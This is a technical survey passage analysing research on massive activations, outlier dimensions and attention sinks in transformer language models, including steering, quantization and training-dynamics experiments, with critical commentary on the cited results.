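| Perplexity on WikiText | 22.84 | 22.83 | 33.55 | 25.46 |
| Average accuracy on ten tasks | 51.6% | 52.2% | 48.5% | 50.6% |
| Retrieval, one fact | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.5% | 79.4% |
| Retrieval, one fact, harder version | 85.5% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 75.3% |
| Retrieval, several competing facts | 65.0% | 71.6% | 2.8% | 56.0% |

The 8-bit results indirectly measure how much the extreme values shrank. When all tokens share one scale, a few huge values leave little precision for the rest, and the standard model almost stopped retrieving facts. Quantizing only the second matrix of each feed-forward block caused nearly all of the damage. V-scale degraded much less, but still noticeably.

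The retrieval gains without quantization were less consistent. With the models' context extended to 8,192 tokens, V-scale raised accuracy with several competing facts from 48% to 62%, but lowered it slightly on the harder single-fact test, from 76% to 74%. On the same test at 4,096 tokens, the V-scale model scored 50% with one 4-bit quantization method, while the standard model scored 78%. The paper's error ranges cover repeated evaluations of the same models, so another training run could give different gains. The models still learned with fewer massive activations, but the results don't establish that V-scale improves retrieval in general.

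Kim and colleagues also reduced gradients with a learned gate that multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The same number multiplies the gradient during backpropagation. In Pythia-410M, the first token's value gradient fell from 25.4 to 5.67 times the average for other tokens, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 320 to 67. But average attention to the first token also fell, from 8.4% to 1.3%, so the activations may have shrunk because the model relied less on its sink. V-scale is a better test in this respect because the sinks remained.

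### What the argument leaves open

The RMSNorm bound gives a size that is large enough, but it doesn't say that a token must reach that size. To keep the gradient below a chosen limit $\tau$, it is sufficient that

$$\mathrm{rms}(x)\ge\frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{\tau}\,\lVert\nabla_y\mathcal L\rVert.$$

If the gain is 1 and the incoming gradient is 100, an activation vector with a root-mean-square size of 100 is enough to keep the outgoing gradient within a limit of 1. In a vector of width 4,096, a single entry of 6,400 is enough to produce that size. An entry of 64,000 would also satisfy the condition, so the condition doesn't limit how large the entry can grow. McClendon and colleagues point this out and attribute the limit on growth to weight decay.

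It is also unclear how training would produce this protection. An optimizer lowers the loss, and smaller gradients at one token don't lower the loss by themselves. Lengthening a vector without changing its direction also doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, so the gradient passing back through RMSNorm is almost exactly perpendicular to the vector and doesn't directly push it to grow longer.

Geometry may provide an indirect mechanism. A vector of length 4 that moves 3 units at right angles to itself ends up with length 5, so larger gradients could lengthen a vector more, until the extra length makes the gradients small. However, this is only a possible mechanism, because the optimizer changes weights, not activations, and Adam removes much of the effect of gradient size. Chen, Lin and Yao don't rule out the data, the optimizer or numerical precision as further influences.

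The gradients from Qwen, Llama and GLM were also measured on finished models, so they may differ from those present when the massive activations formed. The smaller models help because both teams measured them at checkpoints during training. In Pythia-410M, Kim and colleagues saw the largest activation rise from 8.7 to 320 over 56 checkpoints, while gradients became concentrated at the first token in the middle and late layers. The two changes happened together, but that doesn't prove which caused the other.

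The account also explains only the length of the vector, so something else must explain why that length is concentrated along a few axes. A vector with one entry of 10,000 and 4,095 entries of size 1 gives the same protection as a vector with 4,096 entries of size 156. McClendon and colleagues tested this in a 51-million-parameter model by removing large dimensions at the sink one at a time. Whichever dimension they removed, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the token's root-mean-square size. Removing the largest dimension changed that size by only about 5%.

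### What a sink token can represent

If this account is right, a sink token may be a poor place to store information about the text. This is an inference from the formulas, and the V-scale experiments did not test it. Suppose a token's activation vector grows only through its largest entry. Doubling that entry halves the gradient that passes back, but it also halves every other entry after normalization, which leaves less room for information specific to the token.

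Real sink vectors look much like this. Sun and colleagues compared them in Llama 2 7B before and after the block that writes the massive activations. The vectors differed from one another before the block and pointed in almost the same direction after it, because nearly all their length was now in a few entries. Protection from large gradients doesn't require this loss of variety. If all of a vector's entries grew by the same factor, less gradient would flow back through it and it would keep its content.

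Smaller gradients might also limit what earlier layers learn to store at a sink. If a later head could use some fact stored there, the gradient that trains earlier layers to store it would have to pass back through the same RMSNorm, which would shrink it along with the unwanted gradients. This matters little at the first token, which can't receive information from the rest of the text. It could matter more when the sink is a full stop or an end-of-text marker in the middle of the text, which could otherwise hold a summary of what came before.

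## The view that outlier dimensions carry meaning

A sink token's massive activations barely change from text to text, so they can hold little information about a text's content. Many outlier dimensions, by contrast, are large at most tokens and vary in value. Several papers link this variation to meaning, such as the subject of a question or the frequency of a word. Some of these dimensions carry information, but losing it doesn't explain most of the damage from removing them.

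### Dimensions that respond to a subject

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue that large dimensions specialize in particular subjects. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and took 50 questions per subject to find important dimensions and another 50 to test them.

The first step was an exhaustive search that set one dimension to zero at every layer, measured accuracy, and repeated this for every dimension. The table shows the average accuracy over all subjects, with the dimensions ranked separately for each subject by how much zeroing them reduced accuracy.

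| Dimension set to zero | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Most damaging | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| Second | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Fifth | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| Tenth | 52.4% | 69.0% |
| Hundredth | 54.3% | 72.0% |

Chance can explain the small drops in accuracy, but not the drops of 15 and 51 points. One question is worth two points, and among more than 2,000 dimensions, removing some will seem to lower accuracy just by luck. In Gemma, removing any one of 38 dimensions seemed to raise accuracy by two points or more.

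The search is slow, so Roh and colleagues looked for a shortcut based on size. Let $h^n_{l,t,j}$ be the value of dimension $j$ at token $t$ of question $n$ in layer $l$. With $L$ layers, $N$ questions and $T$ tokens per question, the importance score is

$$s_j=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h^{n}_{l,t,j}\right|.$$

The formula averages over tokens before taking the absolute value, so a dimension that alternates between 50 and −50 scores 0, while one that stays at 20 scores 20. The score favours steady values, which is a drawback in a method meant to find content.

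On average, the 100 highest-scoring dimensions included 89% of the ten whose removal did the most harm in a given subject. A random 100 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would include about 4% of them. Size is therefore useful for finding the dimensions that matter, but less useful for ranking them by importance. In Qwen, removing the largest dimension lowered performance by 38 points, removing the second-largest lowered it by 50, and removing the fifth-largest lowered it by only 0.2.

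To see what the large dimensions respond to, Roh and colleagues listed the tokens where each had its highest values in Gemma-2-2B:

- Dimension 334 is highest at the marker that opens the text. After that come the first word and words about the topic, such as "biology" and "Krebs" in a question about cell respiration, or "mathematics" and "probability" in a question about integers.
- Dimension 1046 is highest at digits and mathematical symbols.
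- Dimension 2106 is highest at technical terms in biology, such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in the respiration question and "fatty" and "glycerol" in one about lipids.

Other large dimensions vary with grammar or layout. Dimension 1068 has its largest values at words like "the" and "is", and dimension 1645 at words like "Answer" and "questions".

A language model then sorted the 100 tokens with the highest values in each dimension into categories. In biology questions, 73% of the tokens for dimension 2106 were biological terms, while in mathematics questions most were general words. For dimension 334, 84% were biological terms in biology questions and 53% were mathematical terms in mathematics questions. These shares are hard to interpret because biology questions are full of biological terms and the model was instructed to prefer subject categories. The variances are more convincing.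 Dimension 2106 had a variance of 80 in biology and 34 in mathematics, while dimension 1046 had a variance of 60 in biology and 92 in mathematics. Roh and colleagues also found dimensions of this kind in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### A topic signal on top of a constant

The raw values make dimension 334 look less like a topic detector. In the lipid question, its average over layers is 2,044 at the start marker, 326 at the first word, 147 at "biology" and 121 at one occurrence of "the". The value at "biology" is only 26 higher than at "the", and both are far above 1.2, the average dimension's importance score. The value at the start marker is the same in every question. Dimension 334 seems to combine a sink signal at the start marker, a steady level across the text and a much smaller topic signal.

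Dimension 1046 is also less simple than the token lists suggest. In a question about the area of a triangle, its highest value is 0.4, at a digit, and its tenth-highest is −6.3. It is therefore negative at nearly every token and closest to zero at digits. It can still help distinguish numbers from words, but digits don't strongly activate it in this question.

Setting a dimension to zero removes all these parts. If dimension 334 has a value of 121 at an ordinary word and 147 at a topic word, replacing both with 121 would remove only the topic signal. Replacing both with zero also removes the steady level of 121, and doing so at every layer prevents later layers from restoring it.

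Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, ran the missing comparison on Gemma-2-2B by setting its massive activations either to zero or to their averages. Zeroing them raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, but using their averages left it at 8.05. Perplexity therefore depended on the activations' average values, and removing their variation had no measurable effect. Roh and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of this model, in which removing dimension 334 also removes its value of 2,044 at the start marker. The damage from zeroing also depends heavily on the model. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, Owen and colleagues found that it raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09.

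The Qwen result also looks like a general breakdown. Removing one dimension lowered accuracy to 22%, but a model that had lost only its knowledge of a subject should still score about 25% by guessing. Since Qwen3-8B has massive activations, the loss of a large constant is a plausible cause.

One control supports specialization. Removing a subject's tenth-largest dimension lowered the score by 3.4 points, while removing that of another subject, chosen at random, lowered it by about 1.8. General damage to the model would not produce this difference. But the comparison starts at the third-largest dimension, so it leaves out the two largest. Dimension 334 ranks first in biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science, so any harm from removing it is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

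Most of these dimensions do not show massive activations, although the paper presents its findings as being about them. Dimension 334's value at the start marker looks like a massive activation, but dimension 2106 is an ordinary outlier dimension, since its values stay below 50 in the published examples. Massive activations are unlikely to carry a topic signal. Shi and colleagues found that the vector at the massive-activation token points in nearly the same direction across different tasks, even in Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker.

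### Steering only the largest dimensions

If large dimensions carry knowledge of a subject, changing only those dimensions might improve a model's answers. Roh and colleagues built a steering vector for each subject by subtracting the average activations on questions the model got wrong from those on questions it got right. They added either the whole vector or only its entries in the 100 to 500 largest dimensions.

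In Gemma-2-2B, the selective version raised average accuracy by 3.1 points and the whole vector by 1.5. The selective version did better in 34 of 57 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18. If the ties are left out and each remaining subject is treated as a coin toss, the chance of at least 34 wins in 39 is about one in a million. Counting the ties as losses makes it at least 34 wins in 57, which has a chance of about 9%.

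Coin-toss luck therefore isn't the problem, but the comparison was uneven. For each subject, Roh and colleagues reported the best result on the 50 test questions across all the settings they tried. They tried the whole vector at ten strengths, and the selective version at the same ten strengths with each of five numbers of dimensions, which makes 50 settings. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even if the method is no better.

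Fixing the number of dimensions removes this advantage:

| Dimensions changed | Average gain | Better than whole vector | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 points | 20 subjects | 16 | 21 |
| 300 | 1.86 points | 19 subjects | 12 | 26 |
| 500 | 2.07 points | 21 subjects | 11 | 25 |
| All 2,304 | 1.51 points | – | – | – |

A split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The selective method may have a small advantage, but most of the original lead came from the extra settings. The test had no control that changed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing large dimensions from the benefit of changing fewer. Roh and colleagues also report that selective steering weakened a model's refusal of harmful requests more than whole-vector steering did.

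### Answers in a single dimension

Fine-tuning can also make a single dimension encode the answer to a task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks, each with two possible answers. They then used only the dimension with the highest variance, choosing an answer based on whether its value was above or below a threshold.

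In GPT-2, this rule was right 79.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.9% for the full model. The gap was much larger in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). Sometimes a less variable dimension was more useful than the most variable one. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT lost 23% of its accuracy when the rule used its most variable dimension, but only 0.6% when the rule used its fifth most variable.

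Rudman and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. A dimension with a large constant value has no variance, so this definition includes only dimensions that could carry information about the input. The same outlier dimensions tended to appear before and after fine-tuning, but they may not have encoded the answers beforehand. Fine-tuning trains a model to separate the two answers, and it may use dimensions that already had high variance.

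### Common and rare words

Some outlier dimensions reflect how common a token is. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly values in the outlier dimensions of BERT and RoBERTa correlated with each input token's frequency in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for randomly chosen dimensions.

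Frequency explains one of BERT's two outlier dimensions better than the other. Dimension 381's correlation with frequency peaks in the middle layers, where removing the dimension does the most harm. Dimension 308's correlation is strongest in early layers, but removing it harms word prediction most in late ones. In an example from a late layer, removing both dimensions also erased the strong attention to punctuation and special tokens, so the dimensions support attention as well as tracking frequency.

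Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, each with a vocabulary of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found them in an image transformer, where removing two dimensions lowered accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Word frequency therefore can't explain every outlier dimension.

In newer models, outlier dimensions can affect whether a model predicts common or rare words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 passages. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all activations in that layer. Pythia-12B had 36 such dimensions out of 5,120.

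Setting those 36 to zero lowered next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only the 36 and set the rest to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the passages.

These dimensions favour common words even when a common word would be wrong. In passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States", they still added about 5 to the score of "the" before softmax, which by itself multiplies the word's odds by about 150. The model predicted "States" only because its other dimensions outweighed this increase. The outlier dimensions thus encode which words are common in English, and little about the particular passage.

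Macocco and colleagues found this pattern in five of the eight models. In Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted more common words after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the conflict.

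### Large values in queries and keys

Attention heads also contain large values, which are separate from the massive activations in the residual stream. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the size of every query and key entry across a text. They call an entry a massive value if its size is more than five times the average for its head. Massive values appear in the first layer and occupy similar positions in different heads, but the value vectors have no such pattern.

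Jin and colleagues link the massive values to rotary position encoding, which most current models use to represent word order. The encoding rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle proportional to the token's position. In a head with 128 entries, the fastest pair typically turns by about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. The massive values lie in the slow pairs, which are better suited to carrying content because position hardly changes them. Models without this encoding, such as GPT-2 and OPT, did not show the pattern.

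To test what these values do, the researchers replaced them with an average while the model processed its prompt. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, along with a control in which they replaced other entries.

| Task | Unchanged | Massive values replaced | Other values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative film review | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
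| Finding a code in a 1,024-token text | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter more for understanding a text than for recalling stored facts. The contrast is large, but the tasks differ in other ways. Mathematics problems need long answers, in which errors can accumulate, while a question about a city needs only a yes or no. Guessing would score about 50% on the film reviews, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its output on the reviews also became very repetitive.

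A test with false information separates the two abilities better, since both versions of the model answer the same kind of question. One prompt, for example, contained the false statement that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, followed by a question about whether it was still in the United States. The unchanged models scored about 50%, but they did clearly better than chance with their massive values replaced. Replacing the values seems to have reduced the influence of the false statement while leaving the models some access to the stored fact.

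## What causes massive activations: the optimizer, normalization or attention?

Researchers have blamed massive activations on Adam, on normalization and on the softmax in attention. Standard models use all three, so the most useful experiments change one and leave the rest alone. In these experiments, changing any of the three can make the largest activations much smaller, sometimes while attention sinks remain. Attention and normalization may make a very long vector at the first token useful, while Adam concentrates its length along a few axes. This explanation fits many of the results, but Adam also seems to affect how long the vector becomes.

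### Changing the softmax and the optimizer

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with two changes, both separately and together. One of them, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Softmax-1 has the same effect as adding a token whose score and value vector are always zero to an ordinary softmax. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens all have a score of −10, softmax-1 gives them a combined weight of about 0.04, where ordinary softmax would give them 1, so the head adds almost nothing.

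The other change, OrthoAdam, runs Adam in rotated coordinates. It draws a random rotation $Q$ for each parameter matrix or vector before training. At every step it rotates the gradient, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotates the step back:

$$\bar g=Qg,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,Q^\top\frac{\bar m}{\sqrt{\bar v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\bar v$ are Adam's running averages of $\bar g$ and its square. The optimizer still evens out step sizes, but no longer along the axes the program uses to store the weights.

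In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together lowered first-token kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Heads attended most to the first token in 3.3% of cases, down from 65%, and perplexity barely changed. The table compares each change alone with both together for the 130-million-parameter model.

| Change | First token attended to most | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | Perplexity |
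|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | 2.4% | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 23.1 |
| Both | 1.9% | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 22.8 |

Softmax-1 removed the attention sink with either optimizer, while OrthoAdam without softmax-1 left most of it in place. At the other tokens, kurtosis depended mainly on the optimizer. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate solutions.

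That conclusion fits the ordinary tokens better than the first token. If each change multiplied first-token kurtosis by a fixed factor, both together would have lowered it to about 150. It fell to 10, so each change reduced kurtosis much more when the other was present.

The interaction was even stronger in a Llama-style model of the same size. OrthoAdam alone barely changed kurtosis, which stayed at 436 for the first token and 170 for the others. Softmax-1 alone lowered kurtosis to 208 for the first token but raised it to 181 for the others. With both changes, kurtosis was 4.2 for the first token and 6.9 for the others.

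Normalization also matters. All these models used RMSNorm with a single learned scale. In shorter training runs that combined softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 with single-scale RMSNorm, 188 with LayerNorm and 381 with an RMSNorm that learns a scale for each dimension. Separate scales give the coordinate axes a special role even if the optimizer doesn't, which may be why the outliers came back.

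Kaul and colleagues also tested why the sink forms at the first token. They trained a model in which every token could attend to the first ten tokens, including any that came after it. One of those ten became the sink, but not necessarily the first. Removing the model's information about token order weakened the sink without eliminating it. So the first token's advantage seems to be that every other token can attend to it.

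*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) made a similar comparison on a toy task. Each text begins with a start marker, and its letters mostly follow the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character instead repeats the one that came just before that "t", "e" or space. An attention head therefore has something to copy after these three characters. After any other character it has nothing to copy, and it attends to the start marker.

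When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which gives negative scores a weight of zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, the sink disappeared. The marker also no longer had an unusually short value vector or an unusually long residual vector. When they trained with SGD instead of Adam, the residual vector was no longer unusually long, but the sink and the short value vector remained. They measured the residual vector's whole length, which doesn't change when the axes are rotated, so in this task Adam did more than align the vector with the axes.

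### How a feed-forward block writes massive activations

Massive activations appear suddenly because one or two early feed-forward blocks produce them. This happens in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B. Shangwen Sun and colleagues examined the weights of these blocks to see how they produce such large values.

A feed-forward block in these models expands its input $x$ with two matrices, multiplies the results entry by entry, and returns to the original width with a third matrix:

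$$F(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Because the block multiplies two quantities that both depend on $x$, its output can grow with the square of its input. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes little for the tokens that develop massive activations. If SiLU is left out of the formula, the output in a dimension $k$ that carries massive activations is roughly

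$$F(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $s$ is a direction of length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the amplification. The second form holds because RMSNorm gives every $x$ the length $\sqrt d$.

At a width of 4,096, a vector in a random direction has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096, so it produces an output of about $\lambda_k$. A vector at 45 degrees to $s$ produces an output 2,048 times as large. The block can therefore produce a much larger output for one token than for the rest, even though all its inputs have the same length.

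In Llama 2 7B, all the dimensions with massive activations share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios. Amplifiers this strong occur only in the blocks that write massive activations and in the late blocks that cancel them.

The first token reaches the direction $s$ reliably because it attends only to itself. Full stops and line breaks can reach it for a similar reason. In many early heads, each of these tokens attends mainly to itself, so it receives little information from the surrounding text.

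Normalization also contributes to the amplification. Shi and colleagues traced massive activations in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, layer 7. The RMSNorm before that layer's feed-forward block gives every token vector the same length, then multiplies each dimension by a learned scale. After scaling, the first token's vector was much longer than the others because more of its content lay in dimensions with large scales. The feed-forward block then increased this difference. Shi and colleagues consider the feed-forward block the main source of the massive activations and think the normalization before it controls their size.

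### A direction or a single dimension?

Leaving out SiLU is a less accurate approximation in other models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the first token's values before and after SiLU in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 1 and equal lengths.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Length after SiLU / before |
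|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues accept the approximation only for LLaMA-2-7B. DeepSeek-R1-8B isn't far behind, but the approximation clearly fails for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

They instead trace massive activations to one dimension of the block's input, dimension 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example text, its value after normalization was 8.8 at the first token, where every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, its value was between −0.8 and 1.0, and no massive activations appeared there.

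To test the block without text, Mao and colleagues gave it random inputs and moved the largest entry to a chosen dimension. The output contained massive activations when that entry was in dimension 894, but not when it was in dimension 0 or 1742. Each of the other five models also had one such dimension, though in three of them the value there had to be strongly negative.

Mao and colleagues' mathematics is closer to Shangwen Sun's than the disagreement suggests. They prove that when one input entry $x_i$ becomes very large, the output approaches $x_i^2$ multiplied by a fixed vector. The growth is quadratic in both accounts, but here SiLU only has to pass the neurons that $x_i$ switches on and can silence the rest. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, nearly all of the fixed vector comes from a single column of $W_{\text{down}}$, whose large entries lie in the dimensions that become massive. A single dimension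 is also a direction, so both accounts could describe the same block if $s$ lay close to one axis.

Dimension 894 doesn't fully explain the attention sink, however. Mao and colleagues replaced the first token's value in this dimension and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. It normally received 89% on average. This share stayed about the same at any value above −2.5, and fell to 46% only below −7.5. Ordinary tokens have values around zero, so giving the first token an ordinary value didn't remove the sink, and something else in its vector must support it.

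A model can also develop massive activations without this kind of amplifier. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard block and 3,369 with an older design with only one expanding matrix. It was still 688 when each feed-forward block was a single matrix, and 637 when attention blocks replaced all the feed-forward blocks. In the last two designs, the values built up over many layers. The amplifier explains how a model can reach values in the thousands in one step, but something else must make large values useful, or at least mostly harmless.

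### Why later layers leave the large values in place

Any later block could in principle subtract a massive activation, but most don't, and it persists through nearly the whole depth of the model. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley et al., 2026) suggests that later blocks write normally to the dimensions containing massive activations but read them only weakly, so the blocks can't easily correct these activations. The paper calls this read-blindness.

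They measured it from the weights. Let $r_k$ be the squared weight that a matrix gives to dimension $k$, divided by its average over all dimensions. The blindness score is

$$\frac{1}{1+r_k},$$

which is 0.5 for an average dimension and approaches 1 for one that the matrix ignores. In a Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters, the massive dimensions had median scores of 0.75 for the value matrices, 0.65 for the queries and 0.63 for the matrices that read into the feed-forward block. These are the highest scores across layers. The matrices that write back to the residual stream scored about 0.5. Three other models, including one from the Qwen family, had the same pattern.

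A score of 0.75 means that a matrix's weights for the dimension have a third of the average squared value, or 58% of the usual size. That reduction is modest for an activation hundreds or thousands of times larger than its neighbours, so "blindness" overstates the effect. The late blocks that cancel massive activations must also respond to them somehow.

The key matrices scored only 0.55, close to the score for an average dimension, although a second measure suggested that they also suppress the massive dimensions. This result and the high score for values roughly match what an attention sink requires, because heads must use the large entry to build the sink's fixed key but should take little from it as a value.

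In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, weak reading distinguished the future massive dimensions before amplifier strength did. The feed-forward blocks' blindness scores separated these dimensions from the others by step 2,300, while amplifier strength did so only at step 4,500. This order is evidence against the amplifier as the starting point, but it doesn't prove that weak reading causes the amplification.

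Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then constrained particular matrices so that they responded to every dimension. Constraining the value matrices reduced the largest activation only from 2,270 to about 2,100, and the queries and feed-forward blocks still responded weakly to the massive dimensions. Constraining the feed-forward blocks reduced the largest activation to 681, but 11 massive dimensions still formed. This second test also froze the matrices at random values, so the loss of trainable weights may explain part of the drop.

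Their analysis also casts doubt on the shared direction $s$. In the same model, the amplifying directions of different massive dimensions had a typical cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for ordinary dimensions. The massive dimensions stood out because they were amplified much more strongly, and each had largely its own direction.

### Changing normalization, heads and context length

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one setting at a time. The table shows the largest activation in each model and the share of heads with an attention sink.

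| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Learned gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
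| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

All three changes to normalization greatly reduced the largest activation, but attention sinks stayed about as common or became more common. An extra RMSNorm after each block limits how much the block can add. At a width of 4,096, the RMSNorm's output has a length of 64 before learned scaling, so a single block can't easily add a value in the thousands.

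Unlike RMSNorm, DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately into a fixed range, so a huge entry doesn't shrink the others. A massive activation therefore can't make the first token's vector nearly constant, and it loses the benefit it has under RMSNorm. The heads still made the first token a sink by some other means.

Smaller attention heads reduced both sinks and large activations. The model with heads of size 8 also had less attention capacity, which raised its perplexity. A fairer comparison kept the combined size of the heads the same by using 512 heads of size 8 instead of 32 heads of size 128. In the 512-head model, only 11% of heads had a sink, and the largest activation was 1,205. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys.

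The learned gate multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current token. This nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations without increasing perplexity. Gates that didn't depend on the current token left sinks in about 42% of heads and a largest activation of around 1,900. This supports the view that sinks suppress a head's output when that output wouldn't be useful.

The context-length result is the hardest to explain. When the loss excluded the first 1,023 positions, sinks became much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words, which matters most in short contexts. But if massive activations existed only to support sinks, or only to limit the gradients that sinks collect, they should have shrunk as sinks became rarer, since fewer sinks should collect less gradient.

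The result shows that the number of sinks doesn't determine how large the activations become. It doesn't refute either view, since some heads still had sinks and neither view sets an upper limit on activation size. All of these experiments used AdamW, so they can't show whether another optimizer would change the results.

### How massive activations grow during training

Massive activations are absent at the start of training and grow in a regular way. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted one formula to each of 188 layers:

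$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\kappa x_t}\log x_t+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step and the other five constants vary by layer. In the middle layers, the ratio usually rose logarithmically until training ended. In the first and last few layers, it rose quickly, peaked and then fell.

The formula explained 98.4% of the variation on average, but this is little evidence about the cause, because the researchers chose it after trying several functions, and a formula with five free constants can fit many smooth curves. The ratio can also keep rising after the largest activation has started to shrink.

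McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay causes the median activation to stop growing and start shrinking during training. They continued training a 51-million-parameter model from a point near the peak. Without weight decay, the median kept rising. With it, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate decreased on the usual schedule. This causal evidence applies to the median activation. At a constant learning rate, the massive activation levelled off instead of falling.

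Stronger decay also made the massive activation peak earlier and at a lower value. Peak size was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay halved the peak. McClendon and colleagues explain this as a balance between two forces on the weights that write the massive activation. If $m$ is the activation's size and the weights grow in proportion to it, decay pulls them back with a force proportional to $\lambda m$. If the optimizer's push falls as $1/m$, the two forces are equal when

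$$\frac{c}{m}=\lambda m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The weak point is the $1/m$. The researchers inferred it from the observed peak sizes, so the formula describes those sizes but doesn't independently predict them.

The 7-billion-parameter runs support the same conclusion. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275 instead of 3,818, although fewer heads had sinks and perplexity was slightly worse. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion roughly halved the largest activation, to 1,848, while the share of heads with sinks rose to 63%. The smaller activation would fit a decline after an early peak.

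In the 51-million-parameter model, the weights responsible for the activation kept growing slightly while the activation declined, so decay doesn't simply shrink those weights. The same amount of weight produced less activation, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

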